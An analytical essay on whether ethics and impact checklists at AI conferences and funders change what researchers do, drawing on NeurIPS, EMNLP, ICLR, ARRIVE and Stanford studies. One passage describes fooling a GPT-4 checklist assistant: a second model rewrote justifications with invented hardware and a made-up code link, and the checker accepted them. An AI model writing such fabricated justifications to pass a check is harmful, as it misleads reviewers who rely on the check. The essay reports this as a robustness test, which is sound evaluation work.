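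By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network or having a person approve its actions. These precautions protect the laboratory but don't limit what a stranger can do with downloaded code, and 21 of the teams had made their code public.

The audit measures what authors reported, and some may have done more. In 23 papers the authors did not say whether their code was available, and a few of them may have kept it private for safety without mentioning it. To test how much this could matter, Happe and Cito counted every paper that didn't mention releasing code as having a countermeasure. They also accepted generic advice as a countermeasure, and laboratory precautions as a sign that the authors recognised dual use. On those generous assumptions, authors recognised dual use in 96% of papers and took countermeasures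 in 70%, so a gap remains, though a much smaller one.

These papers were not written in response to a checklist, and offensive security is an unusual field, but the pattern is similar in the 2021 NeurIPS statements, of which 11% proposed a remedy and 2.2% described one that had been carried out. Authors can describe a risk in a sentence at the end of a project, but reducing it may mean running an access scheme, building a defence or giving up the credit for releasing code, and neither the forms nor the reviewers usually require any of this.

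### Why the figures do not form a trend

Someone who puts the headline numbers side by side might conclude that authors have stopped caring about harm since 2020:

| Papers | What authors had to do | What counts as silence | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Write a section on good and bad effects | A statement that the section does not apply | 10% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Say whether they had discussed negative effects | No passage found by a keyword search | 67% |
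| EMNLP 2025, main track | Say whether they had discussed risks | An answer of "no" or N/A | 53% |

The rows measure different things. In 2020 a paper that described only benefits counted as taking part, but its authors should answer "no" to the ACL's question about risks. NeurIPS also required a section in 2020, so some authors with little to say probably wrote a few sentences anyway. The jump in 2021 came when NeurIPS dropped that requirement and began counting any discussion towards the page limit. The jump is good evidence that many authors will not write such a passage unless they have to, but it doesn't show that their opinions changed within a year.

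The conferences also attract different researchers. NeurIPS has a large share of theory and optimisation papers, while EMNLP is devoted to language processing. If anything, this should make EMNLP authors more forthcoming, since language papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had longer statements than computer vision papers, even excluding GPT-3's very long one. Only 2% of application papers opted out that year, but most of the difference between that and EMNLP's 53% could come from how authors opted out rather than from a collapse in concern. In 2020 they had to write a line in the paper saying so, whereas in 2025 they could tick N/A on a form.

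Identifying a trend would require answers to the same question at the same conference over several years. The ACL has made that possible by publishing its forms, and the EMNLP 2025 answers can serve as a starting point. But the switch to an online form that lets authors skip whole parts will change the number of N/A answers and contradictions. A2 should be easier to compare because everyone still has to answer it.

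## Does answering change what researchers do or publish?

A question about harm could lead authors to write more about harm, change the paper itself, change what they release, or choose a different project next time. The table shows what each of these would look like for the team that trained a model to write persuasive health messages.

| Possible effect | What the health team might do | Evidence that would show it |
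|---|---|---|
| More text about harm | Add a paragraph on vaccine disinformation | A comparison of papers written with and without the questions |
| A changed paper | Measure how well the model writes false claims, or remove patients' photographs | Drafts from before and after the authors saw the form |
| A changed release | Give the weights only to vetted researchers | The team's original release plan and a check of what it put online |
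| A changed project | Build a detector of health disinformation instead | Research plans, including plans that came to nothing |

The last effect is the hardest to detect, because a project that researchers drop usually leaves no paper behind.

The best test would be a randomised trial. A conference would give the harm questions to half its authors and a form without them to the other half. Assessors who didn't know which group a paper belonged to would then compare the papers and the releases. None of the main studies of these forms was a randomised trial. Most describe what authors wrote, so they can't show what the same authors would have done without the form. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, note that little is known about how researchers assess and address the harm their work might do, even though more venues now encourage impact statements.

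The evidence is strongest for the first effect, because far fewer NeurIPS papers discussed societal impact after the conference stopped requiring a statement in 2021. For the other effects, we have to rely on related cases.

### Code sharing at NeurIPS

The most encouraging evidence comes from the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than half of accepted papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. Researchers changed what they released as well as what they wrote.

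The checklist probably wasn't the main reason more papers came with code. NeurIPS introduced it together with a code policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, NeurIPS expected but did not require code with accepted papers that presented experiments on a new algorithm. ICML also had a code policy in 2019, and 67% of its final papers came with code, although it didn't adopt a version of the checklist until 2020. NeurIPS had also tried an early version of the checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, most of which lacked code. Both facts suggest that the main cause was the code policy or a trend across the whole field.

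Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the program improved the quality of papers, and they listed whether the checklist benefits authors as an open question.

Reviewers' responses offer a rare check on authors' answers. About 40% of authors said they had provided code when they first submitted, and for 71.5% of those papers, at least one reviewer agreed that the code was there. Some reviewers may not have looked, so authors' answers for the other 28.5% were not necessarily false. A "yes" on safeguards is much harder to check than whether a paper comes with code, which is about the easiest thing on a form to verify.

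### Ten thousand checklists from language conferences

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from four language conferences in 2020 and 2021. These checklists predate the ACL's current form and contained questions about experiments and data but none about harm.

Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number explained about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53), but grouping hides most of the differences between individual papers. On average across items, papers that answered "yes" had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate, and papers that answered "no" had one 0.7 points below it.

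These results don't show that ticking "yes" gets a paper accepted, because a careful team will tend both to report its experiments fully and to write a better paper. The one exception to the trend was papers whose authors answered "yes" to everything, which did worse than expected. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box just to get through the form, and that reviewers judged the papers rather than the answers.

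Reporting seemed to improve after the checklist was introduced. For eight of ten items, authors claimed to report the information more often than researchers had found it in a sample of 50 papers from 2018. But the earlier figures came from people reading the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own work, so some of the rise could come from authors overstating what they reported. Authors' answers barely changed over the next year.

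Only 46% of authors said they linked to their code, and that share showed no sign of growing. Reviewers considered papers with code more reproducible, but accepted them at nearly the same rate as papers without it. If authors get so little reward for releasing code, which the field wants, they can expect little for holding back a model.

### A randomised trial in animal research

Researchers have tested a checklist in a randomised trial in animal research, but not at AI conferences. The ARRIVE guidelines set out what a paper on animal experiments should report, from the number of animals to the conditions in their cages. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but authors kept leaving the information out. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a compulsory checklist would improve reporting.

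The researchers worked with PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, to randomly assign 1,689 manuscripts submitted in 2015 to two groups. Half of the authors had to complete the checklist and give the page where their manuscript covered each item. The other half went through the normal process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a manuscript was in, then scored the 672 accepted manuscripts.

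No manuscript complied fully, with or without the checklist. Full compliance was a very high bar, so the results for individual items are more informative. Of the 38 items assessed, only the description of the animals' living conditions improved by a statistically significant amount. It appeared in 74.1% of papers with the checklist and 52.1% of those without it. The typical paper covered 39.5% of the relevant items with the checklist and 36.8% without it. The journal's office took a median of nine days to handle manuscripts with the checklist and six days without it.

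Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on one item, so it could have missed smaller benefits. In a further analysis without a significance test, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether the researchers had assigned animals to treatments at random, compared with 29.1% in the other group, which would be a worthwhile gain if real.

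The journal also didn't strictly enforce the compulsory checklist. If authors ignored two requests for it, the journal sent their manuscript on anyway, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist. More importantly, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so a paper could proceed even if its checklist gave a page number for information that wasn't there.

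### What carries over to questions about harm

The ARRIVE result is a reason to doubt that the harm questions change what researchers do, because authors in the trial had an easier task. A researcher already knows the temperature of the animal house and can add it to the paper in one sentence. To answer a question on misuse properly, authors have to think through something they may never have considered, and acting on the answer may take them weeks.

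One ARRIVE item comes fairly close to a question about harm. It covers the work's implications for replacing animals in research, using fewer of them or treating them less painfully. Ten of 340 papers in the normal group addressed it, as did ten of 332 in the checklist group. Asking researchers to reflect on harm apparently had no effect when nobody checked the form.

Checklists may work somewhat better at AI conferences. NeurIPS and the ACL publish the answers with accepted papers, so a false answer can embarrass its author. Only a few of their questions concern harm, and Hair and colleagues suggest that shorter checklists generally work better. They also cite evidence that reporting in ten Nature journals improved, relative to other journals, when the journals made authors complete a checklist at the first revision. By then an editor has shown interest in the paper, so the author has a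 strong reason to cooperate.

The rise in code sharing shows that release habits can change quickly once a conference states what it expects, but it is a weaker guide to whether authors will restrict access to their models. Publishing code makes a paper more useful to other people and brings its authors attention. Restricting a model has the opposite effects, and somebody has to run the access scheme. I expect the same kind of form to be much better at getting authors to share their work than to restrict access to it.

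### What authors change after an ethics flag

The closest study of harm questions themselves follows papers that reviewers flagged for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They found ethics flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions, and 1,857 of the flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of these 1,857 papers, read the likely matches and confirmed 446 resubmissions. Then they located each concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

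| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a limitation or a discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, researchers removed identifying information, obtained consent, added a safety evaluation or changed who could get the data. This is the best evidence that ethics review sometimes affects more than text. Changes to wording alone can also help, since an honestly stated limitation can stop a reader from misusing a method.

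The 17% could overstate or understate the flags' effect. Some authors would have added the safety evaluation anyway between one deadline and the next, and there is no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how many. But NeurIPS reviewers have flagged many papers that had nothing wrong with them, and if ICLR's flags are similar, some of the 217 unchanged papers had nothing to fix.

Abandoned projects are a bigger gap. Nishi and colleagues matched only 24% of the rejected or withdrawn papers to a later version. The remaining 1,411 include papers that their authors gave up on. If one in ten of the 1,411 were dropped because of the flag, that would be 141 projects, nearly twice the number that visibly changed. Most of the abandoned projects probably ended for ordinary reasons, such as bad reviews or a student graduating, but we can't tell from this study. It also leaves out accepted papers,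 whose authors may have made changes to satisfy the conference.

Nishi and colleagues read 25 of the review histories in full, and these suggest why so many concerns went unanswered. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors who wanted a better result next time had more to gain from addressing the technical complaints.

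Three of the 25 authors invited agreed to interviews. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another had made a large change, removing a contested part of the paper and recruiting 5,000 participants for a new round of annotation, but described the central criticism as "really about my presentation". Three people can't represent the field, though their accounts fit the pattern in the papers.

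Nishi and colleagues want authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference would check whether the concern remained, without telling the other reviewers where the paper had been submitted before. This seems well aimed at the problem, because authors can currently resubmit until they get reviewers who don't notice the concern. NeurIPS would need to make an exception to its current practice, since it tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper. The proposal would also depend on authors' honesty, except where the earlier reviews are public.

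### A language model that checks the answers

If checklists fail because nobody checks the answers, software might be able to check them. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested this with volunteer authors before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. They uploaded a draft with its completed checklist. For each of the 15 questions, the language model GPT-4 was given the paper, the answer and the official guidance, and it suggested improvements that only the authors saw.

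The assistant received 234 submissions of 184 different papers. In a survey afterwards, about 70% of the 63 respondents found it useful and about 70% planned to change something. The respondents had volunteered for the experiment and then chosen to answer the survey, so both percentages are probably too high.

Goldberg and colleagues compared two versions of the checklist for the same paper in 40 cases. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 of them, and more than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. They changed their answers much less often. Three authors switched their answer on broader impacts from N/A to "yes". Because the comparison covered the checklists and not the text of the papers, it can't show whether these authors wrote a new discussion of harm or noticed that an existing paragraph would do.

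Similarly, of the 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned better justifications and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Five people said they had received useful advice but had no room in the paper to follow it.

The assistant made many mistakes. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. The assistant told one author to provide details about human participants, apparently because the paper discussed "interpretability". Every submission was rated "needs improvement" on at least eight of the 15 questions, which makes the label nearly useless for finding papers with serious gaps.

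The assistant's scores were least reliable on the question about the code of ethics, which matters most for harm. Goldberg and colleagues ran the assistant several times on the same papers to test its consistency. For the other 14 questions, scores varied less between runs on one paper than between different papers. This was not true of the ethics question, where an author could get a different verdict just by trying again.

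The assistant was also easy to fool. The researchers had a second language model rewrite authors' justifications, with up to three attempts and no changes to the paper, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewritten answers described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and gave a made-up link to a code repository, and the assistant accepted both. An author could presumably also invent a committee that vets access to a model.

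Today's models are far better than GPT-4 was at reading, so a new version of the assistant would surely make fewer simple mistakes, but they are also better at writing plausible justifications. A private assistant still seems worth offering, because an author who only wants advice has no reason to give it false answers. A conference that used one to enforce its rules would need to check the answers against something outside the form, such as the page where people download the model.

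The trial had no control group, and the researchers call for randomised experiments. Such an experiment could offer the assistant to a random half of the authors who sign up, then compare the papers submitted by the two groups. Assessors would have to examine the contents of the papers and releases to learn anything about harm, because authors can easily write longer justifications without changing either.

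### When the form arrives too late

Even a perfect check at submission would come after most of the important decisions. By then, a health research team can't get consent from people it never contacted, and it is very unlikely to abandon a year of work.

A team may already have lost control of its model's weights by the time an ethics reviewer objects, because NeurIPS allows preprints. If the team posts its paper and uploads the weights in May, and the reviewer objects in July, the team can take the weights down, but anyone who downloaded them still has them. If the program chairs then reject the paper, the team loses a publication, but the model stays in circulation. At ICLR, rejected papers also stay public.

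Documented cases in which a form or an ethics review stopped a release are hard to find, but review has changed some releases. In 2020, NeurIPS accepted a paper on the condition that a problematic dataset be removed, and a few of the ICLR authors changed how people could get their data after their papers were flagged. Nishi and colleagues do not count those release changes separately, so their study doesn't show how common the changes are. Companies and universities may also have held models back because they expected trouble at review, but they have little reason to announce it.

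A conference could narrow the gap by asking authors to settle their release plan before they post anything, much as USENIX Security expected researchers to report vulnerabilities before they submitted. Nishi and colleagues go further and propose requiring an ethics submission before the full paper. That could catch a bad plan for collecting data while the team can still change it. But it would add another deadline and many more documents to a system that is short of reviewers, and a team could still fill in the form after finishing its work.

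### Reflection before the money arrives

Stanford University asks the questions earlier, when researchers apply for funding. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to a large AI grant program at the university attach a statement on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say how they will address those risks in the design of the research.

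The program first chooses which proposals to fund on merit. At least two panelists from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then read each statement. They can approve it, send comments or ask the researchers to respond. The researchers receive the money only after this process is complete.

Early on, many researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, much as conference authors do. In response, the organisers explicitly asked what strategies would reduce the risk and how the project would carry them out.

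The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones, and in the end it supported every proposal. Two of the cases show how much the results can vary:

- **Tutoring software:** The panel asked whether the software would replace teachers and whether it would neglect students who were likely to drop out. The team committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing it with diverse groups of students.
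- **Stress sensors for the workplace:** The panel worried that employers would use the sensors to monitor staff. After a discussion, the researchers committed to explaining the privacy features of their design in every paper from the project.

The first team agreed to limit what it would build, but the second mostly promised to write something, so asking early may lead only to more writing.

In a survey about the small grants, 58% of the researchers who answered said the review had influenced the design of their project. The figure was 67% among those whom the panel had asked to respond during the review. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again. These results are much better than those for any conference form, but the sample was small, with answers from 23 of 35 projects. A later version of the study, *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence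 interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure.

The survey also relies on researchers' own accounts, and "influenced" could mean a new research plan or one extra meeting. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the program because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A better measure would be whether researchers kept their commitments in the finished projects. The organisers could check this through annual grant reports, where they planned to revisit the commitments.

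By November 2024, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funding. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, whose grants the review covers, reported these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major US funder. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the projects.

In one of those projects, Stanford researchers wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. Their project closely resembles the drug-design model whose developers had never thought about misuse until a Swiss laboratory asked them. While writing their statement, the Stanford researchers drew on the example risks in the instructions and realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons. They committed to stating its intended uses and monitoring how people used it. The panel asked for stronger measures, and the researchers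 consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, then returned for more guidance. According to Stanford HAI, this led to the review's framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

This is only one case, reported by the people who run the program, but the form worked as its supporters hope. The researchers identified the risk themselves, before they received the money, because the instructions gave them relevant examples. NeurIPS could easily include such examples in its own instructions.

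The rest would be harder to copy. A panel of professors can talk to a few dozen teams a year, while NeurIPS receives more than 20,000 papers. Review at the funding stage also misses research that needs no outside grant, including most of what companies do. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the big public funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. Stanford HAI suggested that the NSF add potential harms to the impact statement it already requires and recruit reviewers who can assess them. Funders and conferences would then cover each other's gaps, since a company that skipped funding review would still face conference review if it wanted to publish.

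### Could forms change habits slowly?

Defenders of checklists can reply that all these studies look for effects too soon. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that, in the long term, checklists may matter most as guides for new researchers writing their first papers, who may treat them as a statement of good practice even if nobody enforces them. A student who reads the safeguards question in her first year might plan a gated release in her third. This would also reduce the timing problem, because researchers who see the form too late to change one project could still use it to plan the next.

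I find this plausible, but it is too easy to say about any form that shows no results. The drop in statements at NeurIPS in 2021 counts slightly against it, since most authors had not formed the habit of writing them after one compulsory year, but one year is too short for a fair test. Researchers could test the idea's predictions.

USENIX Security's ethics section becomes optional in 2027, which offers one test of whether the requirement built a habit. If it did, most authors whose work raises ethical issues should still write the section, and those who submitted while it was required should do so more often than newcomers. If the share of these authors who write it drops sharply, the requirement was producing little more than compliance.

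Researchers could also follow students whose first paper went to a conference that asks about harm, and compare them with students in the same subfield whose first paper went to one that doesn't. The comparison would use later work that no form covered, such as models the students uploaded without submitting a paper. More safeguards in the first group would be decent evidence of a lasting habit, although students who already care about harm may choose different conferences.

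A randomised trial would be better still, and NeurIPS is well placed to run one. It already runs randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an ethics board, and changes the subject from year to year. It could give a random half of its authors the current safeguards question and the other half a more demanding version that asks for one specific way someone could misuse the release and a link to the access conditions. Assessors would check the download pages a year later. Because co-authors talk to each other and often submit several papers, NeurIPS should assign whole groups of collaborators to the same version.

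Such a trial would have to be large because authors rarely report taking action. Suppose 2% of papers with a risky release have a working safeguard under the current question, and the new question raises that to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, NeurIPS would need roughly 1,150 such papers in each group, and more if it assigned collaborators to the same group. It might have to combine papers from several years to find that many. The assessors could start with the download pages, which take minutes to check, and read the full papers only where a model or dataset is freely available.
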